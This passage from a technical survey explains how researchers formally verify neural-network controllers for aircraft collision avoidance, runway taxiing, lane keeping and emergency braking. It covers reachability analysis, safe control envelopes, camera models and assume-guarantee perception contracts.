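To cover the full range of speeds, Bak and Tran worked backward. They began with every possible collision and asked which states could have led to it one second earlier, then one second before that, and so on. If a search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's operating range, it has found a path from a permitted start to a collision. If every search runs out of earlier states first, no such path exists.

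The motion is easy to reverse because the aircraft's equations are linear for a fixed turn command. Reversing the network is harder because it requires finding every input that produces a particular advisory. Bak and Tran avoid this by rounding the state to a grid before it reaches the network. Each grid cell then has a single advisory, which they can find by running the network once. In their first attempt, the cells were 500 feet wide in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading, which divided the collisions into 1,267,200 groups.

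Their assumptions all make it easier for the system to be safe. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. A system that has to cope with noise, delays and turning intruders should at least be safe without them.

The search found collisions in less than a minute. Because rounding might have caused them, Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the original networks and no rounding, and the aircraft still collided.

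In one encounter, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer operating range might fix this. In a second encounter, the intruder is catching up from behind and the aircraft is already moving out of its path. The system turns the aircraft back into that path, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened. In a third encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn just before the collision. At that moment the numerical value of the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, which Bak and Tran consider a likely cause.

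They also proved that the system with rounding has no collisions over a narrower range of speeds, 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The check took about 32 minutes. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they again found a collision with the original networks.

Two conditions limit the positive result. First, the proof applies to the networks with rounding, so the aircraft would also have to use the rounding step. Bak and Tran think this could suit certification, because a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table. Second, they check for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 1,300 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in less than 0.8 seconds, so a collision could fall between two checks. Bak and Tran describe a known way to close this gap by enlarging the sets slightly, but they did not apply it. Neither condition affects the collisions they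 found, because those occur in the original system at the moments checked.

Random simulation would have found some of these collisions but not the most extreme ones. Bak and Tran ran 150 million simulated encounters at equal altitude, and on average 17 in every 1.5 million ended in a collision. In another 150 million with a changing vertical separation, about seven did. The fastest aircraft in those seven flew at 343 feet per second, whereas the backward search found a collision at 964 feet per second.

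These collisions show why proofs of the Reluplex properties do not establish that ACAS Xu is safe. A network can satisfy a property that requires a turn and still turn the aircraft into the intruder's path. It also satisfies the property when a slow aircraft turns as early as the system allows and still collides. In the second case, the network's advice may be the best available, and the fault would then lie in the operating range.

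Bak and Tran's result is narrower than their paper's title might suggest. They analysed an early neural-network prototype, not the certified lookup tables. They did not run the tables on the same encounters, so some of the networks' failures may have come from the tables. A collision in the model also does not indicate how often collisions would happen in service.

### Proving which commands are safe for unlimited time

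Most reachability tools prove safety only for a fixed period, often a few seconds, but a cruise control has to keep a safe distance however long the trip lasts. The deductive approach avoids this limit by working out which commands are safe in each state before considering any particular network.

For example, suppose the one-number system with next state x + u is unsafe when x is above 3 or below −3, and an engineer decides to keep x between −2 and 2. A command u is acceptable if x + u is in that range. If the system starts in the range and receives only acceptable commands, it is still there after one step, and therefore after every later step. Such a range is called an invariant, and the set of acceptable commands is a safe control envelope.

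For a network f, one obligation remains:

for every x from −2 to 2, −2 ≤ x + f(x) ≤ 2.

This condition is a network property because it concerns a single pass through f. A verifier can check it without following the loop, and a successful check proves that the system stays safe forever. The controller −0.5x passes, and so does a network that always outputs zero, because the envelope requires only safety, not good performance. A network that fails the check may still be safe. For example, a network that sometimes takes x to 2.1 and then brings it back leaves the engineer's range but never gets near 3.

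*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) applies this reasoning to vehicles that move in continuous time. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for stating and proving facts about programs that control physical motion. An engineer uses it to prove that an envelope is safe, or takes a proven envelope from the control-theory literature. The method, VerSAILLE, then derives a formula relating the current state to the network's command. If a verifier shows that the network satisfies this formula for every state in the invariant, the safety proof for the envelope also applies to the network.

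Their running example is a car approaching a slower one. The envelope always permits full braking but permits other accelerations only under certain conditions. Suppose the car is closing the gap at 10 metres per second, can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and updates its command every 0.1 seconds. If it brakes now, it needs v²/2B = 10 metres to stop closing the gap, where v is the closing speed and B the braking rate. If it first accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for one period, it closes the gap by about 1 metre and then needs about another 10.4 metres to brake. The envelope can therefore permit this acceleration only when the gap is more than about 11.4 metres.

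This condition contains the square of the speed, but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote a second method, Mosaic, which replaces each curved boundary with a conservative approximation made of straight pieces and passes the resulting linear problems to an ordinary verifier. If the verifier reports a counterexample, Mosaic checks it against the original curved condition and discards it if the approximation caused it. Mosaic also avoids analysing the same inputs repeatedly. In their collision-avoidance study, a simple rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion separate problems, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

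That study concerns VerticalCAS networks with 270 neurons each. Other researchers had already proved a safe envelope for this kind of system, and Teuber's group checked the networks against it for intruders in level flight. There is one network for each previous advisory, and they examined eight, leaving out "clear of conflict" advisories:

| Previous advisory | Result | Time for the full analysis |
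|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 21 minutes |
| Do not descend | Safe | 17 minutes |
| Six advisories to climb or descend at a minimum rate | Unsafe | 3.7 to 5.5 hours each |

For each unsafe network, the tool listed every region of the input space that contains a violation, about 5,300 to 49,400 regions per network. In one example, the system tells the pilot to climb and then switches to telling the pilot to descend, which leads to a near-collision six seconds later. Developers could use this list to retrain the network or decide where a fallback controller should take over.

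The two safe results do not show that VerticalCAS as a whole is safe. When one of these networks issues a new advisory, a different network takes over, and that one may be among the six with violations. Both results also assume that the intruder flies level. In a less complete search with climbing and descending intruders, Teuber's group found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

The same study includes a network that steers an airship in changing wind. It performed very well on average, but the analysis proved it unsafe in large parts of the input space, because certain unlikely gusts make it fail.

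The deductive approach partly answers the objection that nobody can write a useful specification for a network. VerSAILLE derives the network's specification from a safety proof for the moving vehicle, so satisfying it has a known consequence for the whole system. But someone has to find and prove an envelope and an invariant, and the verifier has to cover every state in the invariant instead of small neighbourhoods. Teuber and colleagues' largest networks have 270 neurons, which they consider close to the limit for properties that cover the whole input space.

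### Other ways to join the two proofs

Vehicle is a language for connecting network verifiers to Agda, a program for writing computer-checked proofs. An engineer can prove in Agda that a system is safe if its network has a certain property, then import a verifier's result that the network has it. Teuber and colleagues note that Vehicle accepts only linear properties in a standard form. Vehicle could therefore express the obligation for the one-number system, but not the car's braking condition, which includes the square of the speed.

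Verification with RoboChart divides the work similarly but starts from the robot's software. Engineers use this modelling language to describe control software as state machines that exchange signals, and one component can be a trained network. They reason about the software in the proof assistant Isabelle and check the conditions on the network with the verifier Marabou. This can expose errors in how the rest of the program uses the network's output. A proof about the software alone does not establish how the robot moves, so proving that it avoids obstacles also requires a model of the robot and its surroundings.

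### What the proofs assume about sensing and motion

Each of the aircraft proofs replaces the real encounter with a simpler one:

| Analysis | What the network receives | How the aircraft move | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clavière and colleagues | The exact state, once a second | Fixed speeds, equal altitude, straight-flying intruder, instant turns | Until the intruder leaves sensor range, at most 20 seconds |
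| Bak and Tran | The exact state, rounded to a grid | Constant speeds, straight-flying intruder, instant turns | Unlimited, with collisions checked once a second |
| Teuber and colleagues | The exact state | Intruder in level flight | Unlimited |

The assumptions about motion are easier to relax. An engineer can add a bounded disturbance to the equations, as Teuber's group did for wind acting on the airship, and the proof then covers every disturbance within the bound. The reachable sets grow and the proof becomes harder, but the method stays the same. The engineer still has to measure the real vehicle to show that it behaves as the equations describe.

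The tools can also include a simple sensor, such as one that measures a distance with a bounded error, but the requirement on the network then becomes stricter. In the one-number system, the network f(x) = 2 − x meets the obligation with no margin, because it always takes the state to 2, the edge of the invariant. If its estimate of the state is too low by 0.2, its command is too high by 0.2 and the next state is 2.2, outside the invariant. With the same error, the controller −0.5x never takes the state beyond 1.1. Both controllers can be proved safe if the inputs are assumed to be exact.

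To include sensing errors in the proof, the engineer needs a bound on them that holds in every state the proof covers. For a radar or a transponder, the engineer may be able to start from an accuracy specification. For TaxiNet, the bound has to cover every image the camera could take from each position on the taxiway.

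## Proofs that include a model of the camera

To analyse a loop with a perception network, a reachability tool needs the set of images that the network could receive at each step. No formula gives all the images that a real camera could take from a set of positions. Dividing the space of possible images into pieces is also infeasible, because halving the range of each pixel produces 2¹²⁸ pieces even for the small taxiing network, whose images are 8 by 16 pixels.

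Researchers therefore replace the camera in the proof with a camera model g, a function that computes an image from the state s. If f is the network, f(g(s)) is a single function that maps a few state numbers to an estimate or command, and the tools can treat it as a controller network. The proof holds for a vehicle whose camera takes exactly the images that g produces.

### Computing the image from geometry

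If the scene consists of known shapes, g can be derived from optics. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2019) applies this idea to a robot with a lidar scanner, which measures distances with laser beams. The paper divides a two-dimensional room with straight-edged obstacles into regions where each beam hits the same wall regardless of the robot's position in the region. Within each region, the scan is a linear function of the robot's position plus a constant.

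Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, did the same for a camera on an aircraft approaching a runway. The image is 16 by 16 pixels and shows only the two long edges of the runway. A pixel is 1 if one of these edges passes through it and 0 otherwise. The camera model checks this by comparing the signs of a few sums, which ReLU neurons can do because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The model is therefore a network with 68 neurons per pixel for each edge, and its weights come from the geometry, without training.

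Perspective is hard to model with a ReLU network because a point's place in the image depends on its sideways offset divided by its distance, and ReLU networks cannot divide. Santa Cruz and Shoukry describe the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway edge fall in the image, which moves the division from the camera model to the equations of motion.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry also derived a network property from the landing requirement. They divided the states into 4,096 cubes and asked how far the command anywhere in a cube could differ from the command at its centre before the aircraft might enter an unsafe region within 20 steps, or two seconds. The answer was 1.1 radians per second of pitch, a loose limit for a requirement that rules out only one region. A network verifier can check this limit one cube at a time. The check resembles local robustness, but the neighbourhood consists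 of aircraft states instead of pixel values, and the tolerance comes from the requirement on the aircraft. They report that their network passed, with an average time of 76 seconds per cube. Their published times cover 100 random cubes and the first 500.

Their model allows no noise in the image. Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, added it. They extended the geometry to any flat target made of polygons, such as a road sign or painted runway markings, and used the camera model to train a network that estimates the camera's pose, meaning its position and orientation. They then derived a bound on the network's error:

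error ≤ (δ + η)(L_g L_f + 1) + L_f √n + ε

The group tests the network on a grid of poses with spacing η, and ε is the largest error at any grid point. δ is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image. L_g limits how fast the image changes with the pose, and L_f limits how fast the estimate changes with the image. n is the number of pixels in which the real image may differ from the model's. For example, if L_f is 0.01 metres, allowing 100 wrong pixels adds 0.1 metres to the bound.

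The wrong pixels can be anywhere in the image, scattered or clustered. But a large object in front of the target, or a change of lighting across the whole image, can make more pixels wrong than the budget allows. Handling other objects around the target requires a separate filtering stage with its own assumptions.

To compare the model with a real camera, Santa Cruz and colleagues photographed a road sign with an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness. The sign's corners were within about 3 pixels of their predicted positions at a resolution of 640 by 480, and within 1 pixel at a low resolution. Even a small shift can use up much of the budget, because moving a 100-pixel edge by 3 pixels changes 300 pixels.

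Two terms in the bound, δ and L_g, need more support. The group estimates δ from a sample of poses, so two distant poses outside the sample might produce the same image. L_g has to be finite, but a black-and-white pixel jumps from 0 to 1 when an edge crosses it, however small the movement. A repaired proof could count how many pixels can flip between a pose and the nearest grid point, and add that number to n.

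### Learning the image from examples

Katz and colleagues argued in 2021 that complicated real scenes, where skid marks and lighting also affect the image, often have no exact geometric model. They instead trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images and another learns to distinguish them from the training images. The generator improves until the other network often fails to tell them apart.

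Their generator takes the aircraft's cross-track and heading errors plus two random numbers, which stand for everything else that changes the image, such as how much of a centre-line dash is visible. They trained it on 10,000 images taken along one 200-metre stretch of runway in the flight simulator X-Plane. Verifiers could not easily handle this generator, so the group trained a simpler one, with four layers of 256 neurons, to imitate it.

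They joined this generator to the taxiing network and divided the aircraft's states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering commands that could result from any state in the cell and any values of the random numbers. They then used the equations of motion to compute which cells the aircraft could reach next, and traced which cells might lead off the runway.

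The analysis proved that the aircraft stays within the runway's 10-metre limits wherever it starts across the runway's width, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. In the undecided cells, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, so it probably has no time to turn. For all starts within 10 metres and 10 degrees of the centre line, the reachable set shrank to a small region around the line within 16 seconds and stayed there. Most later work on learned camera models builds on this study. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still described the combination of GAN and controller as the state of the art.

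The proof depends on the range allowed for the random numbers. The group trained the generator with values from −1 to 1, but early verification results showed odd images near the ends of that range. They then restricted the proof to values from −0.8 to 0.8, which excluded the odd images and possibly some realistic ones.

Suppose the earlier one-number system with the controller −0.5x now uses a camera and network that estimate the state as x + z, where z is a random number between −r and r that changes at every step. The next state is then 0.5x − 0.5z, and the reachable set settles at the range from −r to r. If the real variation corresponds to r = 0.1, a camera model with r = 0.3 makes the set three times too wide. A model with r = 0.05 gives a narrower set but leaves out half of the real variation. For a GAN, an engineer has no independent way to tell which r is right, because z does not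 correspond to anything physical.

### Removing the random input

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, dropped the random numbers, so their camera model produces one image per state. To train it, they slide a blank patch across each original image and record how much the controller's command changes. Pixels that affect the command count for more when training compares the generated image with the original. The training loss also penalises any difference between the controller's commands for the two images.

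They tested the model on a braking task in the driving simulator CARLA and on three standard control tasks from OpenAI Gym. With the same starting sets and verifier, replacing it with a GAN gave bounds on the safety margin 1.9 to 69 times as wide.

A large set of states still produces a wide range of images. On average, the camera model and controller accounted for 67 to 78% of the excess width of the reachable sets, and the vehicle's dynamics for the rest. Splitting the starting set helps, but the best variable to split is not always obvious. In CartPole, where a controller balances a pole on a moving cart, the cart's speed affects later commands because it determines where the cart appears in every later image. This is easy to miss because the speed hardly affects whether the pole stays up and does not show in the current image.

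Action-guided splitting finds such variables by simulation. For each variable, the method cuts the set in half, simulates one run from the centre of each half, and adds up the differences between the commands in the two runs. It then splits the set along the variable with the largest total. If earlier simulations suggest that a set contains both safe and unsafe starting states, the method instead tries to separate them. A poor split wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because every verdict comes from the reachability calculation.

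The table gives the share of starting states still undecided at the time limit, which was 400 seconds for the first two tasks and 800 for the others. The last column gives the average difference between runs with the camera model and runs with the original images, as a share of each state variable's range.

| Task | Undecided, action-guided splitting | Undecided, best other method | Difference between runs |
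|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar (drive up a hill) | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.07% |
| Pendulum (swing towards upright) | 4.3% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| CartPole | 8.2% | 17.9% | 0.80% |
| Braking | 55.6% | 61.0% | 4.45% |

The decided states include some that the tool proved to violate the requirement. The runs are also short: 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds for CartPole and two seconds for braking. The braking car starts at about 6 metres per second, 6 to 8 metres from a stopped vehicle, and must neither hit it nor stop more than 3.5 metres short. Even in this small set of starting states, the tool left more than half undecided.

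A camera model that produces only one image per state also leaves out changes in lighting and weather. If the training images show a runway only at noon, the proof does not cover the same runway at dusk.

### Giving the random input a physical meaning

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett) keeps a random input but ties it to something measurable. In the paper's colour version of an emergency-braking task, this input is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. The state determines the geometry of the image, and the sun's height changes its brightness and colour. A proof over the full range of this input therefore covers a stated set of lighting conditions, but not rain or fog, which the model leaves out.

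The car in this task starts up to 60 metres from a stationary obstacle, at up to 30 metres per second. A perception network estimates the distance from a 32-by-32-pixel image, and a controller sets the brakes using that estimate and the true speed. The group divided the starting conditions into 10,000 cells and began with falsification, searching for failures by simulation. If any of 5,000 random runs from a cell ended in a collision, they marked the whole cell as falsified, although other starting conditions in it might be safe.

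They then applied forward reachability analysis to the remaining cells and split them further where the bounds were too loose. If that failed, they took the set of states that the forward analysis had reached partway through the run and used backward analysis to try to show that none of them could lead to a collision in the time left.

An earlier method by Cai, Fan and Bak had left 38% of the greyscale version undecided:

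| Version and camera model | Method | Proved safe | Falsified | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, GAN | Cai, Fan and Bak | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale, same GAN | Combined procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, stochastic world model | Combined procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Backward analysis produced 3,774 of the 6,536 greyscale proofs. In the colour version, the group had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells.

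Most of the falsified cells are due to the limits of the brakes. The car can decelerate at no more than 7.93 metres per second squared, so it needs about 57 metres to stop from 30 metres per second. The falsified cells make up about 35% of the starting space, and in roughly 32% of the space even full braking from the start cannot prevent a collision.

The only complete result uses the older GAN, whose four random inputs have no physical meaning and range only from −0.01 to 0.01. The colour result uses the more meaningful camera model, but it replaces the benchmark's original perception network, which uses attention, an operation that is hard to bound. The replacement is easier to verify but less accurate. In about 10 GPU-hours, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with the replacement and 10 with an attention network of the original size. The average distance error was 0.38 metres for the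 replacement and 0.17 metres for the attention network.

### From the model's images to the real camera

Santa Cruz and Shoukry object to learned camera models because only tests on samples connect them to the camera. A geometric model has a similar problem once the runway has worn paint or puddles, since its equations describe an ideal lens and clean markings. The studies differ in how they measure the gap, and only one includes it in its bound:

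| Study | Images used for comparison | Measure | Included in the guarantee? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Cruz and Shoukry | None | None | No |
| Katz and colleagues | X-Plane simulator | Distance to the nearest generated image | No |
| Geng and colleagues | CARLA and Gym simulators | Differences in pixels, commands and runs | No |
| *Stochastic World Models* | CARLA and X-Plane simulators | Differences in pixels and image structure | No |
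| Santa Cruz and colleagues | Event camera, one road sign | Position of the sign's corners | Yes, as a limit on wrong pixels |

All the comparisons for learned models use simulated images, so a second gap remains between the simulator and a physical camera. Only one guarantee allows for a difference from the real image, and it bounds the error in a pose estimate. An engineer would still have to prove that a vehicle is safe with errors up to that bound.

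Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the generated image closest to each training image. From the distances between them, they found that one of their generators produced only images from between the centre-line dashes. But this method depends on the training images being representative, and a small distance in pixels does not guarantee a similar steering command.

In the emergency-braking task, the stochastic world model reproduced unseen colour images with a typical pixel error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.191 for a GAN. This comparison may favour the new model, because its training images came from the same set of simulated drives as the test images. The taxiing comparison is more convincing, because the new model was more accurate than Katz's generator even though the generator's training had included the test images. Still, an error of 0.118 is about 30 brightness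 levels out of 255, which is larger than the differences a typical local robustness proof can cover.

Pixel accuracy can also be misleading. When Geng and colleagues trained their MountainCar model without the term for matching commands, its pixel error was slightly lower, but the difference between runs rose from 0.07% to 3.05%. When they gave that term far more weight, the images became much less accurate, but the runs stayed close. A camera model can therefore be useful without producing realistic images, but a model fitted to one controller may fail for the controller's next version.

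For the safety proof to carry over, the real images only have to produce commands that the proof already covers. For every state s in the analysis and every image I that the real camera could take there, this requires

smallest f(g(s, z)) ≤ f(I) ≤ largest f(g(s, z)),

where z ranges over the permitted random inputs. An engineer can relax this condition by proving the loop safe with some extra error in the command. In the one-number system, suppose the next state is 0.5x + e, where e is the extra error, and x must stay between −2 and 2. The system remains safe as long as e is never larger than 1 in either direction. The camera model then has to be accurate only to within that margin.

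The published measurements do not establish such a margin, because they are averages over samples. In the braking task, the average difference in the command was 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the largest could be much greater. If every error had the average size and the same direction, the car's position could change by up to half a metre over two seconds.

Geng and colleagues propose a statistical bound on the difference between runs as future work. Sampling can support such a bound, but only for conditions like those sampled. If an engineer checks 1,000 independent images and finds no command outside the margin, there is 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of such images would produce one. At 20 images per second, a rate of 0.3% would still mean a violation about every 17 seconds.

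Failures found with a camera model are easier to check than proofs of safety. An engineer can try to recreate a particular collision on a test track, but no set of track tests can confirm a proof in the same way. Akinwande and colleagues also cite evidence from robotics that failures found in learned world models occur in real systems.

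## Contracts that say what the network must deliver

A proof that uses a camera model covers only the images that the model can produce. Researchers can avoid this limit by leaving images out of the proof and analysing only the controller and the vehicle. They work out which estimates would keep the vehicle safe, and this becomes a requirement on the camera and network that engineers can then check separately.

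### The assume-guarantee rule

A contract pairs an assumption about what a component receives with a guarantee about what it then delivers. Păsăreanu and colleagues apply this idea to TaxiNet by dividing the loop into two parts. The vehicle part contains the controller and the dynamics, which receive estimates and produce true positions. The perception part contains the camera and the network, which receive a true position and produce an estimate. For a safety property P and a condition A on the estimates, the assume-guarantee rule is:

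- If the vehicle part satisfies P whenever the estimates satisfy A,
- and the perception part always produces estimates that satisfy A,
- then the whole system satisfies P.

Existing tools can check the premise about the vehicle, because it involves a few numbers and no images. VerSAILLE divides the work the same way for controller networks, but here a verifier cannot check the premise about the network, because nobody can describe every image the camera could take.

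The argument for the rule proceeds one step at a time, as for an invariant, because an acceptable estimate in a safe state always leads to another safe state. The rule is therefore not circular, even though the estimates have to satisfy A only in the states that the vehicle reaches, and those states depend on the estimates.

### A lane-keeping example

Suppose a car is x metres to the right of the centre of its lane and has to stay within w = 1 metre of the centre on either side. The network reports x + e, where e is its error. At each step, the controller moves the car back by a fraction k = 0.2 of the reported distance. Wind and bumps push the car sideways by d, which is never more than D = 0.1 metres in either direction:

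x′ = x − k(x + e) + d

Let E be the largest error the network can make. The worst case at the right-hand edge, where x = w, is that the network puts the car E metres too far left while the wind pushes it right. The next position is then

x′ = w − k(w − E) + D,

which is no greater than w only if

E ≤ w − D/k = 1 − 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 metres.

The left-hand edge gives the same limit. Condition A is therefore that, for every image taken from within the lane, the estimate is within 0.5 metres of the true position. A larger error can take the car out of the lane. If the network's estimate is always 0.6 metres too far left and the wind always pushes right, the car drifts until 0.2(x − 0.6) = 0.1, which is 1.1 metres from the centre.

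The half-metre limit depends on the width of the lane, the controller and the wind. Raising k to 0.4 would raise the limit to 0.75 metres, so engineers can sometimes relax the requirement on the network by changing the controller. If k stayed at 0.2 but the wind could push the car by 0.2 metres per step, the limit would be zero and the network would have to be perfect.

A single limit for the whole lane is stricter than necessary, because a car in the middle has room for larger errors. Writing z for the estimate x + e, the car stays in the lane at the next step, whatever the wind does, exactly when

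5x − 4.5 ≤ z ≤ 5x + 4.5.

| True position | Estimates that keep the car in the lane |
|---|---|
| Centre | From 4.5 m left to 4.5 m right |
| 0.5 m right | From 2 m left to 7 m right |
| 1 m right | From 0.5 m right to 9.5 m right |

At 0.5 metres right of centre, the network's estimate can even be on the wrong side. At the edge, the estimate must be on the correct side and at least half the true distance, but overestimates are safe. This condition is the weakest assumption for the car, because any estimate it excludes could take the car out of the lane. The condition covers only safety, and a car whose estimates were as inaccurate as it allows would drive very badly.

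For vehicles modeled in continuous time, *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* similarly checks the premise about the vehicle. It searches for the worst combination of estimation errors and disturbances over a fixed period and tests whether the controller keeps the vehicle safe under that combination.

### The weakest assumption for TaxiNet

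Păsăreanu's group computed the weakest assumption for the taxiing aircraft automatically. They modelled the controller and dynamics as a labelled transition system, a finite set of states with named moves between them. The coarsest version has three cross-track bands, divided 2.7 metres on either side of the centre line, and three heading bands, divided at about 11.7 degrees in either direction. The network can therefore give nine estimates, and the controller responds to each by going straight, turning left or turning right. Leaving the taxiway or turning more than 35 degrees leads to an error state.

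The group first checked this model with perfect estimates and found no path to an error state, so any remaining danger had to come from perception. They then let the network give any estimate at any time. The algorithm works backwards from the error states, adding any state from which the aircraft's own motion leads to an error whatever the network does next. It then forbids an estimate in each state where that estimate would lead to an error state. The weakest assumption consists of all sequences of true positions and estimates that contain no forbidden estimate.

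Păsăreanu and colleagues proved that a camera and network satisfy this assumption exactly when the whole modelled system is safe. They calculated the assumption without using images or information about the network, so it applies to any network, camera or weather.

The assumption describes sequences, but the group also extracted local specifications from it, each of which lists the acceptable estimates for one true state. A network that meets all of them satisfies the weakest assumption. In the three-band model, the aircraft can reach seven true states without an error, and the published model gives these requirements:

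| True position and heading | Safe commands | Acceptable estimates, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Centre, roughly straight | Any | 9 |
| Centre, pointing left | Straight, right | 6 |
| Centre, pointing right | Straight, left | 6 |
| Left, roughly straight | Straight, right | 6 |
| Right, roughly straight | Straight, left | 6 |
| Left, pointing left | Right | 3 |
| Right, pointing right | Left | 3 |

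The last row shows how a wrong estimate can be harmless. The aircraft is between 2.7 and 8 metres right of the centre line and points more than 11.66 degrees to the right, so it has to turn left. Three estimates produce that command. One is entirely correct, one has the correct heading but puts the aircraft in the centre band, and one has the correct position but a roughly straight heading. If the network makes both mistakes at once, the aircraft goes straight and leaves the taxiway.

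The size of the error is a poor guide to whether this specification accepts an estimate. If the aircraft is 7.9 metres off the line and the network reports 2 metres on the other side, the specification accepts this 9.9-metre error as long as the heading is right. But if the true values are 2.8 metres and 11.7 degrees, and the network reports 2.6 metres and 11.6 degrees, the specification rejects the estimates because both fall just inside the wrong band.

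An engineer can check a local specification on single labelled images, without running the aircraft. This check counts an estimate as a mistake only if it could lead to an unsafe state, whereas the usual test counts any estimate that differs from the truth. Boeing is using the specifications to help work out requirements for the network. The group suggests that training networks against the specifications might give better results, because the network would have more freedom, but it has not tried this.

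The guarantee applies to the discrete model, which greatly simplifies the aircraft's motion. In that model, an aircraft that goes straight while in the middle heading band never leaves its cross-track band. A real aircraft moving at 5 metres per second and pointing 10 degrees off the line drifts sideways at almost 0.9 metres per second and would cross the whole outer band in about six seconds. Later versions of the model have up to 101 cross-track bands but still only three heading bands. Before relying on the assumption, a certifier would need evidence that the model includes every motion the real aircraft could make.

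### A monitor that uses only the estimates

During taxiing, the aircraft does not know its true position, so it cannot check an assumption about that position. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore computed a second assumption that involves only the network's estimates. A monitor on the aircraft can check the estimates against this assumption as they arrive and abort the taxiing at the first violation. This check during operation replaces the unproved premise about perception.

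The monitor can do this because the modelled aircraft starts from a known position and moves predictably. Each estimate determines a command, and each command determines the next true position. For example, the monitor permits any estimate at the start, when the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead. If an estimate then makes the controller turn right, the monitor moves to a state that accepts only estimates that produce a left turn. The method depends heavily on the motion model, because an unmodelled gust or slippery patch could move the aircraft without the monitor detecting it. For less predictable systems, an assumption about estimates alone may be much stricter, or may not exist at all.

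The monitors are small. With three cross-track bands, the assumption has 7 states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and dynamics. With 101 bands, the assumption has 301 states and the model has 92,709. The group computed this larger assumption on a laptop in 82 seconds. The number of states in the assumption grows in proportion to the number of possible estimates, so a flight computer could easily run such a monitor.

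To find out how often the monitor would interrupt taxiing, the group combined the model with error rates measured on Boeing's 11,108 test images. They confirmed that the modelled aircraft with the monitor never breaks either safety requirement. But the probability that the network violates the assumption approaches 1 as the run gets longer. It rises much more slowly for the more accurate of the two networks tested.

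A violation here means that the monitor aborts, not that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Still, almost any network that sometimes makes a forbidden error will eventually trigger an abort. If the chance of such an error were 1% at every step, 63% of runs would end in an abort within 100 steps. At 0.1%, about 10% would. The monitor thus turns unsafe errors into aborts, and the network's accuracy determines whether the aircraft can complete a useful trip.

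### Perception contracts

A weakest assumption ignores how the actual network behaves, so a real network may fail to meet it in ways that nobody expected. A group around Sayan Mitra at the University of Illinois instead starts with data about the network's errors. Their perception contract is a function M that gives a set of permitted estimates for each true state. It has to meet two conditions, which correspond to the two premises of the assume-guarantee rule:

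- Conformance: in every state and environment covered, the real network's estimate lies in M.
- Correctness: the vehicle stays safe whichever estimate from M it receives.

These conditions are in tension. Any network conforms perfectly to a contract that permits every possible estimate, but such a contract rarely keeps the vehicle safe. Permitting only the true value keeps a well-designed vehicle safe, but no real network conforms to that contract.

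Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, proposed a compromise that uses both data and the safety requirement to define the permitted set of estimates. They divide the states into cells and use regression in each cell to find where the network's estimates usually fall, which gives the centre of the set. They then compute how far an estimate can move from the centre before the controller might break the safety requirement, and use a slightly smaller distance as the radius.

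In the lane-keeping example, suppose a cell contains positions from 0.8 to 1 metre right of centre, and the network's estimate is typically 0.2 metres too far left. At the edge of the lane, the estimate must be at least 0.5 metres. The typical estimate there is 0.8 metres, which leaves a radius of 0.3 metres. If the cell instead covers 0.8 to 0.9 metres, the worst position is 0.9 metres, where any estimate of zero or more is safe. The typical estimate there is 0.7 metres, so the radius is also 0.7 metres. Smaller cells can therefore allow larger errors, because the worst position in a cell limits the error allowed throughout that cell.

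### Lane keeping with a real perception network

Hsieh's group tested the method on a simulated Polaris GEM e2, a small electric vehicle. Its perception network, LaneNet, finds lane markings in images of 512 by 256 pixels, and other software then calculates the car's distance from the lane centre and its angle to the lane. The car must stay within 2 metres of the centre. The contract covers positions up to 1.2 metres from the centre and angles up to 15 degrees. The group built the contract from at least 300 images per cell, collected from roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn.

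A program-analysis tool confirmed that the controller's code, combined with the contract and a model of the car, meets the requirement used to show that the car stays in its lane. The group then measured how often LaneNet's estimates fell within the contract. In several cells of the finest version, which has 160 cells, they did so for more than 90% of test images. The match improved with finer cells and when the group tested only on two-lane roads, where images vary less.

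In other cells, including those around the lane centre, hardly any estimates matched, because the group's proof requires that the car's tracking error never grow from one step to the next. In the lane example without wind, a car 5 centimetres right of centre would meet such a requirement only if the estimate lay between 0 and 0.5 metres right. At the centre, the estimate would have to be exactly zero. No network is that accurate, but a car near the centre of its lane is in no danger. Requiring only that the car stay within 1 metre of the centre permits errors of up to 4.5 metres there.

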